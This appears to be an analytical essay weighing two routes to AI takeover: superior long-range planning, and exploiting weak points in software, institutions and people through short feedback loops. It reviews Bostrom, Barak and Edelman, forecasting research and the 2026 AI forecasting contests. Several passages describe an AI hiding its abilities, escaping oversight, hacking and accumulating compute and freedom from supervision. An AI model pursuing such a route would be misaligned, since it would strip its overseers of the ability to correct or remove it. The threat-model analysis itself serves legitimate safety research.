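# Exploiting vulnerabilities versus forecasting the world as routes to AI takeover

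## The two arguments and where they come from

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, so that people can no longer correct or remove them. Researchers disagree about whether any AI would attempt this and how an attempt could succeed. In one scenario, the AI wins by planning years ahead better than humanity can, much as a chess engine out-plans a grandmaster. Sceptics answer that the world is too unpredictable for such planning to work, whoever does it. Others think an AI could succeed without that foresight by finding and exploiting weak points in software, institutions and people's judgement, and learning within minutes or weeks whether each attempt had worked.

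The wider term *loss of control* covers any outcome in which powerful AI systems pursue goals that conflict with humanity's interests and people cannot stop them. An AI attack that destroyed both civilisation and the AI itself would be a loss of control but not a takeover.

### Bostrom's six abilities

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), including the term *decisive strategic advantage*, which means a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that whether a technology provides such a lead depends on the holder's situation. A technology that would have won the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating rivals can also require more than the ability to destroy them, since the holder may need to be safe from any attack they could still mount.

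Readers of KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post in an online reading group on the book *Superintelligence*, argued over whether the Spanish conquests in the Americas were a real case of a small group seizing power. Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire with a few hundred men, but epidemics and large numbers of local rebels helped them. One participant thought the rebels made the analogy to AI better, because an AI could also win by backing one human faction against another.

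Bostrom lists six abilities that could produce a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 8*, a later post in the reading group, summarises their uses:

- **Intelligence amplification:** raising its own intelligence, and through that gaining abilities it lacks.
- **Strategizing:** reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- **Social manipulation:** winning human support and escaping human control.
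- **Hacking:** taking over computers, money and infrastructure, and again escaping control.
- **Technology research:** creating military force, surveillance or space transport.
- **Economic productivity:** earning money to spend on the rest.

Bostrom calls these "superpowers" and sets two standards for them. To have the superpower of technology research, economic productivity or intelligence amplification, an AI must substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. For strategizing, hacking and social manipulation, its skill must be high compared with that of its rivals, its targets or the security experts it faces. This second standard is lower, and it rises when security experts are better equipped.

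The takeover scenario in the book relies on strategizing, with the AI working out a robust long-term plan and hiding its abilities while it prepares. Bostrom also discusses a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Bostrom remarks in an aside that the planning in this scenario takes only human-level skill, since a human mind invented all of it. The superhuman part is the technology research. The book therefore already contained the idea that a takeover might not need a superhuman planner.

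Doubts about the link between intelligence and power are just as old. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected that Bostrom assumed a large gain in intelligence would bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a superintelligence facing humans to a human facing a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant facing a mouse.

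### The case against takeover by planning

Eight years later two computer scientists, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), turned that sort of doubt into a worked-out argument. The full title ends "by playing '3-dimensional chess'", their phrase for strategies too deep for humans to follow. In premises, the argument runs:

1. Some future AI will far outperform today's humans across many fields, and some AI of that kind will have long-term goals.
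2. Its opponents will be future humans who have powerful short-term AI at their disposal.
3. A takeover therefore requires that, in several key domains, *only* AIs with long-term goals are powerful. Otherwise the humans could match the AI with tools of their own.
4. Short-term AI can be about as powerful as long-term AI at any work that people can judge on its own merits, such as code, designs or scientific papers.
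5. Only long-range strategy is left as a possible source of advantage for the long-term AI, and there the returns to intelligence diminish as the horizon grows.
6. So a malicious long-term AI would have no insurmountable advantage over humans with short-term AI.

Barak and Edelman accept the first premise for the sake of argument. Its second half, the existence of a powerful AI with long-term goals, is their "Loss-of-Control Hypothesis 1". The requirement in premise 3 is their "Hypothesis 2", and their essay mainly argues against it.

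Both arguments rely on the distinction between short-term and long-term goals. In their usage, an agent has a goal if pursuing it is the simplest explanation of the agent's past actions. A goal is long-term if reaching it takes planning on the scale of world conquest, over long periods and among large numbers of other agents. Picking stocks to maximise next week's return is a short-term goal, while finding a strategy to maximise a company's market value over a decade is long-term. AI with short-term goals can still act in the world, for example by driving cars or executing trades. People can't assess a ten-year strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out, whereas they can test a bridge design before building the bridge.

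One reader of the essay thought this classified occupations badly. The reader argued that mathematicians follow research programmes for years without knowing whether they will succeed, while many executives plan only for the next quarter. The reader's example from mathematics was Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman eventually turned into a proof.

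For premise 4, Barak and Edelman rely largely on how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a system tries sequences of actions and receives a reward at the end. If every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of reaching any reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. In an invented example with a one-in-ten risk per step, about 35 percent of ten-step attempts would succeed, but only about 1 in 38,000 hundred-step attempts would. Barak and Edelman expect developers to go on using short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word, and most of a system's abilities to come from that training rather than from later experience on the job. A worker reads perhaps 2 million tokens (word fragments) a year, while a system trains on a trillion or so, which would take the worker half a million years to read (Barak and Edelman write five million, apparently a slip).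 They also think engineers may be able to extract useful short-term modules from a long-term system. Critics pressed them hard on whether short-term training could produce long-term goals by accident.

Premise 5 concerns long-range forecasting, which means predicting how actions will affect whole societies over years, accurately enough to choose between strategies. Barak and Edelman compare societies to the weather. In both, sophisticated models beat simple ones over short periods, but at some horizon every forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb. The remaining error is irreducible error, which no amount of skill or data can remove.

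They support this with the test scores of Swedish men at army entrance, which Dal Bó and colleagues had broken down by occupation. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Doctors scored about 1.2 above it but earned a third as much as those executives. Barak and Edelman reason that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, around three standard deviations above the mean.

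This seems to me the weakest part of the essay's evidence.

Firms select executives for many traits, and any selection for charisma, contacts or luck lowers the average test score, even if every extra point of intelligence helps. In the same data, executives' scores rise with the size of the firm, from about 0.4 standard deviations above the mean at the smallest firms to 0.85 at the largest. No sample of Swedish men includes the level of intelligence that a far more capable AI would have.

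The essay's central thought experiment is a competition between two firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. In the human-led firm, an AI adviser can simulate the effects of a decision and recommend it with a reason that people can check. For example, it might recommend selling a product at a loss because that will raise market share. The AI chief executive can offer a strategy that is optimal over the long run but has no compact explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that only an enormous tree of moves and counter-moves can justify. The firm benefits only if it follows the strategy to the end on trust.

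Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that strategies of this kind work outside games, and they doubt that a corporate board would follow one blindly. They cannot rule out that an AI might instead have a superhuman gut feeling for business, but they find nothing in the successes of deep learning to suggest it. They expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

They sort Bostrom's list the same way. Hacking, technology research and economic productivity are work for engineers, scientists and middle managers, so humans can have short-term AI do it for them. Intelligence amplification may run into hard limits if progress depends mostly on computing power. They doubt outright that an intelligence advantage helps much with social manipulation, and give the example of a person trying to talk a dog out of a bone. In strategizing, they expect unpredictability to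 reduce the AI's advantage.

### The reply: short plans and weak points

The contest between the two firms has no room for a competitor that breaks into the other firm's computers. Yet Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI to surpass current human performance at hacking. A commenter under the essay, offering a guess at how Yudkowsky would answer, built on exactly this kind of skill. Suppose a superintelligent AI really had no advantage in long plans. Then, the commenter wrote, it would make "simple short-term plans where it has advantage", beginning with computer networks. Written out in the same form as the sceptical argument, the reply is:

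1. An AI with no advantage in long plans would choose short plans in areas where it does have one.
2. Security, institutions and human judgement all contain weak points that such an AI could find and use.
3. It would use them faster than people, with AI of their own, could close them or undo the damage.
4. Using enough of them would leave people unable to correct or remove the AI.
5. So an AI could take over without being better than humans at long-range forecasting.

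The commenter came close to the fourth premise by calling the spread of the AI's code across many computers a point of no return. But the commenter did not argue for the third premise, and the conclusion does not follow without it.

The skill in question is short-horizon competence, which is skill at tasks whose success shows within minutes to weeks, so that the agent can test, correct and retry. Such an agent steers by feedback control, repeatedly observing and correcting instead of predicting the whole course in advance. The weak points are vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software, rules, organisations or people's judgement that let someone obtain what the system's designers meant to deny. An exploit is a usable way for an attacker to benefit from such a flaw. Defenders can repair flaws, but repairs take time. In software, the patch window is the time between when a fix is published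 and when it is installed on a given machine.

### Where the two sides part

The reply denies that a hostile AI could gain an advantage only through long-range strategy. It does not dispute the sceptics' claim about forecasting. Evidence that nobody can forecast a society five years ahead would therefore support Barak and Edelman's fifth premise without refuting the reply. Evidence that AI forecasts such things well would damage their argument. The reply would then be less necessary, but it could still be true.

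Barak and Edelman have most reason to deny that the AI would outpace defenders who also have AI. They suggest, for instance, that humans with short-term AI could greatly extend the use of formally verified software, which is mathematically proven to meet its specification. Two quantities matter here. The offence–defence balance is how much a defender must spend to stop an attacker who spends a given amount. The capability gap is the difference in relevant skill between an AI and its human opponents, counting the AI tools those humans use.

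The point that humans will have AI tools too predates the essay. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's post in 2014, one participant imagined an AI competing with a human to devise trading strategies, and another replied that the realistic competitor was a human teamed with a narrow AI. The first agreed, but cited a chess match in which the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, playing with an older engine rated about 3050, lost 3.5–0.5 to an engine rated 3290. Under the standard rating formula, an engine rated 240 points higher would be expected to score about 3.2 out of 4, so the grandmaster did not visibly improve on the weaker engine's expected result in those four games. The match suggests that the quality of the defenders' AI may matter more than whether a human works with it, although, as Barak and Edelman would point out, chess favours machines more than politics or business does.

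Persuasion is a separate dispute because Barak and Edelman doubt that the AI would have much of an advantage there in the first place. Experiments on how far AI can change people's beliefs and actions bear directly on that question, which the example of the dog and the bone will not settle.

The last disagreement is over whether many local successes would give an AI control. One of the essay's authors, answering a reader, guessed that a deceptive and power-seeking AI with no advantage in long-term planning would become another such actor in a world that already has them. Criminals and hostile states constantly exploit weak points without gaining control over everyone. A defender of the reply therefore has to show why an AI's gains would accumulate and last when theirs have not.

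### Whether the authors have changed their minds

When the two cross-posted the essay to the forum LessWrong, they noted that it fitted Barak's views better than Edelman's. Barak returned to the subject in March 2026 with *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, which describes exponential growth in capabilities and improvements in alignment that are real but too small for the rising stakes.

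Barak's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026) discusses an OpenAI model that had refuted the planar unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. The summary of the model's reasoning filled 125 pages, and Barak concluded that such a model can clearly "conceive and execute long-term plans". This is mostly consistent with the 2022 essay, which never said that such an AI was impossible, only that AI would have no competitive advantage in long-term planning. The essay's definitions also make a proof a short-term product, however long the reasoning behind it, because mathematicians can check it on its own merits, and the model did not have to predict how millions of people would behave.

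Barak's reasons for optimism have changed more than the conclusion. Barak still thinks that if things go wrong, it probably won't be through a takeover by scheming AI, but does not rule it out and expects warning signs.

The argument now relies on the observed behaviour of current models, whose failures tend to stay close to the task they were given and do not serve a hidden goal of their own. This behaviour lets developers use some AI systems to monitor others. Barak also expects that AI will eventually help defenders against hacking more than it helps attackers.

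One passage in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* comes closer to the critics' view than anything in the earlier essay. Barak is discussing human misuse of AI, and models attack and defence as a game. A player with a significant intelligence advantage could predict the opponent's strategy, and could also have strategies the opponent does not know exist. Barak would guard against this by making sure that well-intentioned actors have far more computing power than malicious ones and use it wisely.

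## The limits of forecasting, for humans and for AI

Barak and Edelman compared societies to the weather, which is hard to predict because the atmosphere is chaotic. Two almost identical starting states drift apart exponentially fast. Forecasts become random about 15 days out, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (September 2026), and more precise measurements of the current atmosphere postpone that point only a little.

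### Why better measurement helps so little

Suppose a forecaster measures the state of a system with a small initial error δ, and the error grows at a rate λ. After a time T the error is δ multiplied by e^(λT). The forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for the time at which this happens gives the forecasting horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

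The forecast horizon grows with the logarithm of Δ/δ, the ratio of the tolerable error to the initial error, so halving the initial error always adds the same amount of time to the horizon. Doubling the horizon requires squaring that ratio, so if the initial error was a thousandth of the tolerable error, it must fall to a millionth.

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a ball bouncing among three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. The disks have radius R = 2 cm and stand in a triangle with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. If the ball arrives slightly off its predicted path, it hits the curved edge of a disk at a slightly different angle, and the bounce doubles the difference in angle. When the ball reaches the next disk, its distance from the predicted path has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R, which is 5. The growth rate λ is therefore ln 5, or about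 1.6 per bounce.

If the initial error is the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then 12 bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the forecaster can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk.

A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre would allow predictions for only about three bounces. Making it a million times more accurate would add ln(10⁶)/ln 5, or about 9 more, and bring it down to the scale of atoms. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle then stands in the way, because fixing the ball's position more tightly makes its velocity less certain. Heninger's simplifications mostly favour the forecaster, since the calculation ignores errors in the ball's velocity and the bumpers of a real machine. A superintelligence with better cameras might out-predict people at the eighth bounce, Heninger writes, but it would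 meet the same ceiling soon afterwards. (Professional players get around the problem by keeping the ball away from the disks.)

### Whether societies behave like pinball

Nobody has measured λ for a society, and a society probably has no single value of it. A scandal in the last week can decide an election, while populations change slowly. A 1980 forecast listed in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, about 4 percent above the actual figure of about 6.1 billion.

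Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, raised a more basic objection in the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay. Many chaotic systems, such as a pinball on a table, can only move within a bounded set of states. Forecasts of such a system eventually converge to one fixed probability distribution that doesn't depend on the starting point. Kosoy argued that economies and technologies don't behave this way on any relevant timescale. Physics must eventually limit growth, but humanity is far from those limits, and long-term trends in output and technology have not settled into a fixed distribution. There could therefore still be plenty of room for an AI to have an advantage in long-term planning.

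Barak answered that the future has a predictable component and a chaotic one. The predictable component may keep growing, but a simple baseline such as a trend line already captures it about as well as anything can. The chaotic component is effectively noise over the long run. Barak added that complicated rules are more sensitive to noise than simple ones, citing theorems about Boolean functions (functions of yes-or-no inputs). Kosoy found this suspect without a more rigorous statement. Kosoy replied that processes run on many timescales at once and influence each other, so a planner could start with the slow processes and work backwards to the fast ones that affect them.

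Kosoy seems right that chaos theory alone can't establish the sceptics' premise. The theorems Barak mentions concern inputs that flip at random, and showing that political strategy resembles this would take a separate argument. But Kosoy's objection doesn't show that a cleverer forecaster would beat the trend line. Kosoy and Barak both accept that parts of the distant future are predictable. They disagree about whether skill improves on a simple baseline, and there is some evidence on that from human experts.

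### Political forecasts over 5 to 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. For each question, the experts rated the likelihood of three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, according to Jason Collins's blog post *Expert Political judgment*. The main questions were about events one, three or five years ahead.

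*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) returns to the data from Tetlock's book and gives a more careful account of what the book found. The experts did beat chimpanzees throwing darts, but they struggled to beat experts from other fields. They also had trouble beating base rates (how often such things had happened before) on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. This fits Barak's view that a simple baseline captures most of what anyone can know. Tetlock and colleagues also point out that the book had no data on horizons beyond five years. Readers often took the book to show that experts predict no better than the chimps, and Tetlock helped spread that image. An article he co-wrote, excerpted in Farnam Street's *The truth is that prediction is hard often impossible*, put most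 experts only marginally above the chimps at five years.

The newer study examines forecasts that look up to 25 years ahead. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had also asked some forecasters how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 questions covered changes to national borders as well. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly. They reasoned that a fair test had to be easier than naming the American president 25 years ahead, but harder than seeing that Pakistan was a greater proliferation risk than Ireland.

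Specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation, but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster as the forecast range grew on topics where expertise had given no advantage at shorter range. So how far ahead people can forecast depends on the subject, and knowledge can extend that range in some cases.

The result is fragile, though. The samples were small, the forecasters had little time to think, and anyone with postgraduate training in a relevant discipline who saw the topic as central to their work counted as a specialist. The specialists' advantage grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, but disappeared when they rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war. Forecasts can be scored against only one actual outcome per question, and if either of these near misses had happened, it would have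 changed how skilled the specialists appeared.

Some human error in long-range forecasts comes from a tendency to underestimate how fast risks add up, rather than from chaos. If the risk of nuclear war is 1 percent a year, and each year is independent of the others, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. An AI that did the arithmetic would make better long-range forecasts of this kind than people do, without knowing anything more about the future.

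Over shorter periods, skill makes a clear difference. The best human forecasters in tournaments that Tetlock helped to run are known as superforecasters. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found, according to Hindustan Times, that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. In pinball, making the horizon five times as long would require raising the ratio Δ/δ to the fifth power. Skill evidently extends the horizon much more easily for political questions within a year, perhaps because ordinary forecasters leave so much available information unused.

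Superforecasters' general skill doesn't always beat knowledge of the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that 169 people answered in 2022 and that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on these questions.

### A prediction that AI would not pull ahead

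In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied the idea of irreducible error to AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that people can keep control of AI as they have of earlier technologies, and it makes predictions that could test this view. It predicts that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

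Their reason is that such tasks have high irreducible error and trained people are already close to it. Scott Alexander quotes the passage in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026). He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on most things but had found no decisive refutation of this claim.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For each question, it is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. These results are averaged over all questions, and lower is better. Someone who says 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

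The Brier score also gives a way to write irreducible error down. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

Skill can eliminate the part of a forecaster's expected Brier score that comes from misjudging the probability, but not the part that comes from the event's randomness. For an event with a 70 percent chance, even a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, not far below the 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. In these terms, Narayanan and Kapoor think that trained humans have already made the first part small.

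Nobody can observe p, and its value depends on what information counts as available. Someone who reads the newspapers might give a candidate a 50 percent chance of winning an election, while someone who has read every local poll might say 80 percent. A better forecaster may therefore reduce error that looked irreducible. If AI clearly beats the best human forecasters, that can refute Narayanan and Kapoor, but a draw can't prove them right.

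### The contests of 2026

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark ForecastBench, announced that AI and human forecasters were nearly tied. ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Dataset questions are about series such as economic indicators or share prices, and AI has an advantage on them because it helps to look up large amounts of data. Market questions come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and more often require judgement about one-off events.

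According to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July several were statistically indistinguishable from them overall. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI had done before. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. Parity came about four months before November 2026, the central estimate extrapolated in the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

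The humans in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024, and the newer AI systems answered entirely different questions. To compare them, ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, calculates that superforecasters beat the market price by 0.017 and Cassi's system beat it by 0.022. The superforecasters' figure is based on only 57 questions.

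Dominus also pointed out that both human and AI forecasters on the main leaderboard could see a recent market price before answering. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. ForecastBench's baseline models scored 68 when their instructions included the price and 51.5 when they didn't, on a scale where always guessing 50 percent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Copying the price would have scored about 71. Much of the measured skill on market questions therefore comes from the crowd that set the price. An AI making secret plans would have no market price for most of the events it cared about.

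Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the parity claim. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* (2026), Hatch called for a contest in which both sides have the same questions, starting time, information and scoring rules, and said that the leading AI developers had not answered the company's open invitation. Hatch expects AI to do very well where data are plentiful and conditions stable, but considers it untested on geopolitics, policy and strategic risk. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, although it is also building AI tools. Its objection to the old baseline is still fair, and the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats.

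The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* had warned that a single new round would help only temporarily, because the human forecasts would start going out of date again while the AI kept improving.

There has been a contest on shared questions, with different humans. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly matches a team of ten professional forecasters, its "Pros", against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's score in each season, where zero would mean that the two teams did equally well:

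| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). But four of the ten Pros beat every bot when ranked individually. Hatch would object that Metaculus Pros are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, who have to qualify through at least 100 questions and work in teams. Still, this comparison comes closest to the test Narayanan and Kapoor described, because it compares a team of trained humans with AI on the same questions.

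AI did better still in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with a horizon of about four months. In the spring of 2026, a bot from the company Preseen came third, behind two humans. Metaculus users then gave a 15 percent chance that a bot would win the summer cup. A bot won it in September, and other bots took second and fifth place. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

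A single cup involves a good deal of luck, and the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. Even so, de Neufville now thinks the best language models are close to the best humans on social and political questions, having written a year earlier that they could not compete.

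Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still held at the end of 2026, but barely, because AI had caught up with trained humans without clearly passing them. The bots' scores had been rising quickly until then, and the prediction will turn out to be interesting only if the scores now level off.

### How much better forecasts could get

Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, concludes in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026) that most things people want to predict are about as hard to predict as next month's weather, and that AI forecasters will become slightly superhuman at best in the next couple of years. In 2010, Reeves and colleagues compared prediction markets with simple statistical models on American football, baseball and film takings. The markets' errors were only about 3 percent smaller than the models' for sports and 6 percent smaller for films. Reeves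 leaves open what a real superintelligence might do.

Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues deliberately make games unpredictable by using salary caps and draft systems to keep teams evenly matched. Reeves and colleagues had anticipated this objection and found that the markets' advantage was still small when they looked only at games between winning and losing teams. Alexander's better evidence comes from geopolitics, where any limit that applies to football evidently does not apply. On Metaculus questions, the Pros improve on a 50 percent guess by 0.13 Brier points, about three times the improvement in the sports data.

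To estimate how much room remains, Alexander used a scale on which Metaculus Pros score about 35, the elite forecasting team Samotsvety scores 40 to 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. Three comparisons with past progress gave three guesses at where AI might top out:

- **56**, if AI improves on the best humans by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models in Reeves's study.
- **65**, if it improves on Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety improved on ordinary superforecasters.
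- **85**, if the best human forecasters are as far from perfect play as the best human chess players, which Alexander puts at about three pawns.

Alexander then imagines a market at 50 percent on an event that will happen. The three AIs would give it 54, 56 and 62 percent on average. Alexander admits that this arithmetic is rough and that much of the input came from AI, but still puts the chance that AI ends up far beyond top humans at about 70 percent.

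These numbers are averages over events that happen, so small changes in them reflect larger changes in individual forecasts. Suppose the AI is well calibrated, so that events it rates at 75 percent happen three times in four, and that it leans towards the event half the time and against it half the time. Where the market gives 50 percent, an average of 54 percent then means the AI gives about 64 or 36 percent, and an average of 62 percent means it gives about 75 or 25. An AI with the higher average would make a great deal of money on prediction markets, at least until others had the same system, but it would still be wrong about a quarter of the time on those questions.

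Reeves's disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor matters more for takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor treat forecasting as a test of whether AI will stay near the human level in other high-stakes areas. Reeves thinks forecasting is the exception, and that AI will become far better than humans at most other things. On that view, a plateau in forecasting would be no more reassuring than AI's failure to beat people at a children's board game that involves no skill, because limits on how well AI can predict elections don't imply similar limits on how well it can hack.

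### From months to years

Most of the evidence for parity between AI and human forecasters concerns questions that resolve within weeks or months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted in April 2026 that the resolved ForecastBench questions were skewed towards the shortest horizons. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge when forecasting years ahead, but AI forecasters of this quality haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

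Agreement between AI and human forecasts doesn't show that they are accurate. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, and they answered 7 and 8.8 percent. A human superforecaster said 5 to 10 percent. All three may be relying on the same base rates, and if those are misleading, all three estimates will be wrong.

In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) counts this among several underestimates of AI progress, and suggests that the usual method of starting from a historical rate and adjusting slightly may fail in this field. Some experts consulted for the article thought the errors were correlated and amounted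 to only one large miss. Either way, an AI planning a takeover would have to forecast events during the same kind of rapid change that these forecasters misjudged.

Planning also requires forecasts of what would follow from an event, as well as whether it will happen. Tournament forecasters may predict whether a party will win the next election, but a planner needs to know what will happen if it wins, and whether the victory will be the cause. For example, a government may lose office because the economy is already failing, so a bad economy after the election doesn't show that the new government did the damage. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander a year later that AI was probably still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. Causal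 forecasts are harder to score because nobody can rerun history. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

AI systems that only match human superforecasters in accuracy are already much faster and cheaper. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while an AI system produces one in minutes for a few dollars. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Alexander attributes such profits largely to speed and diligence, since an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. The developer did not expect to repeat this result, because the easy profits were gone and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. The advantage shrank once opponents had comparable AI, as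 Barak and Edelman would expect.

An AI planner could compare thousands of possible plans using forecasts that take little compute, but each long plan would still be risky. Suppose a plan depends on correctly predicting ten independent events, and the best human forecasters can predict each one no better than a coin toss. They would get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts. The AI at the bottom of Alexander's range, right 64 percent of the time, would succeed about once in 90 attempts, and the one at the top, right 75 percent of the time, about once in 18. Both would do far better than the humans, but the plan would still almost always fail. This calculation assumes that the planner makes all ten predictions at the start and never revises them.

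## Acting effectively without long forecasts

A plan that depends on ten predictions, each with a 50 percent chance of being right, works about once in 1,000 attempts if the planner has to make every prediction at the start. If the planner can instead take one step at a time, see at once whether it worked, and try each step up to three times, the chance of completing all ten steps is (1 − 0.5³)¹⁰, or 26 percent, with each try still having a 50 percent chance of success. With five tries per step, it is 73 percent. The improvement comes entirely from seeing results quickly and surviving failures, since the planner predicts no better than before.

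### Three kinds of horizon

"Long-term" can describe three different things about an agent. Its *forecast horizon* is how far ahead it predicts the effects of its actions. Its *task length* is how long it works on a job before finishing. Its *goal distance* is how far in the future its ultimate goal lies. Barak and Edelman combine these, because they define a long-term goal by the planning it requires. Under that definition, an agent cannot have a distant goal without needing a long plan.

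How far away a goal is, how long the task takes and how far ahead one must predict often differ. In the discussion under the essay, Barak expected that a self-driving car would eventually get from New York to Los Angeles by breaking the trip into many small tasks of getting from one point to the next. The trip takes days, but the car only has to predict other drivers a few seconds ahead. A demographer who projects the world's population 20 years ahead makes a long forecast, but the task may take a week. A worker who pays a fixed sum into a pension every month has a goal 40 years away, but the task takes minutes and does not require predicting the stock market in any particular year.

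The worker does rely on one long-range prediction, that savings will be useful in old age. This prediction is crude and holds in most futures, so making it takes no special skill. An AI with a distant goal would also need some idea of what would help it reach that goal, though "more computing power and less supervision" might be enough to start with.

In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, said he thinks most planning is short-horizon behaviour, such as reasoning or revising a plan, applied to a question about the distant future. He allowed that some mental work, like forming new concepts or coming to understand a field deeply, may effectively involve longer horizons.

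Barak's own view of good strategy fits this picture. He argued that in a chaotic world, simple strategies that make measurable progress tend to work better than very complex ones. A company may sacrifice profit for growth, but it has to improve on something it can measure. In his exchange with Vanessa Kosoy, he suggested calling a strategy purely long-term only if no combination of short-term measures explains it. By that standard, an AI that steadily gained money, computers and freedom from oversight would not be following a purely long-term strategy, however distant its goal. The claim that intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-range strategy would then not apply to that AI.

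### Steering by feedback

A thermostat can keep a house at 20 degrees all winter without a weather forecast. It uses feedback control, with one measurement and one switch, to turn the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough.

In Heninger's idealised pinball, each bounce multiplies an error by 5. An error of 0.1 mm becomes 0.5 mm after one bounce, 2.5 mm after two and 12.5 mm after three. After four it is 62.5 mm, and the ball may miss a disk that is only 40 mm across. If an agent could watch the ball and nudge it back to within 0.1 mm of the intended path after every second bounce, the error would never exceed 2.5 mm. The agent could then keep the ball among the disks for any number of bounces while forecasting only two bounces ahead.

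More generally, if an error δ grows by a factor g at each step and the agent corrects it every k steps, the error never exceeds

δ × gᵏ

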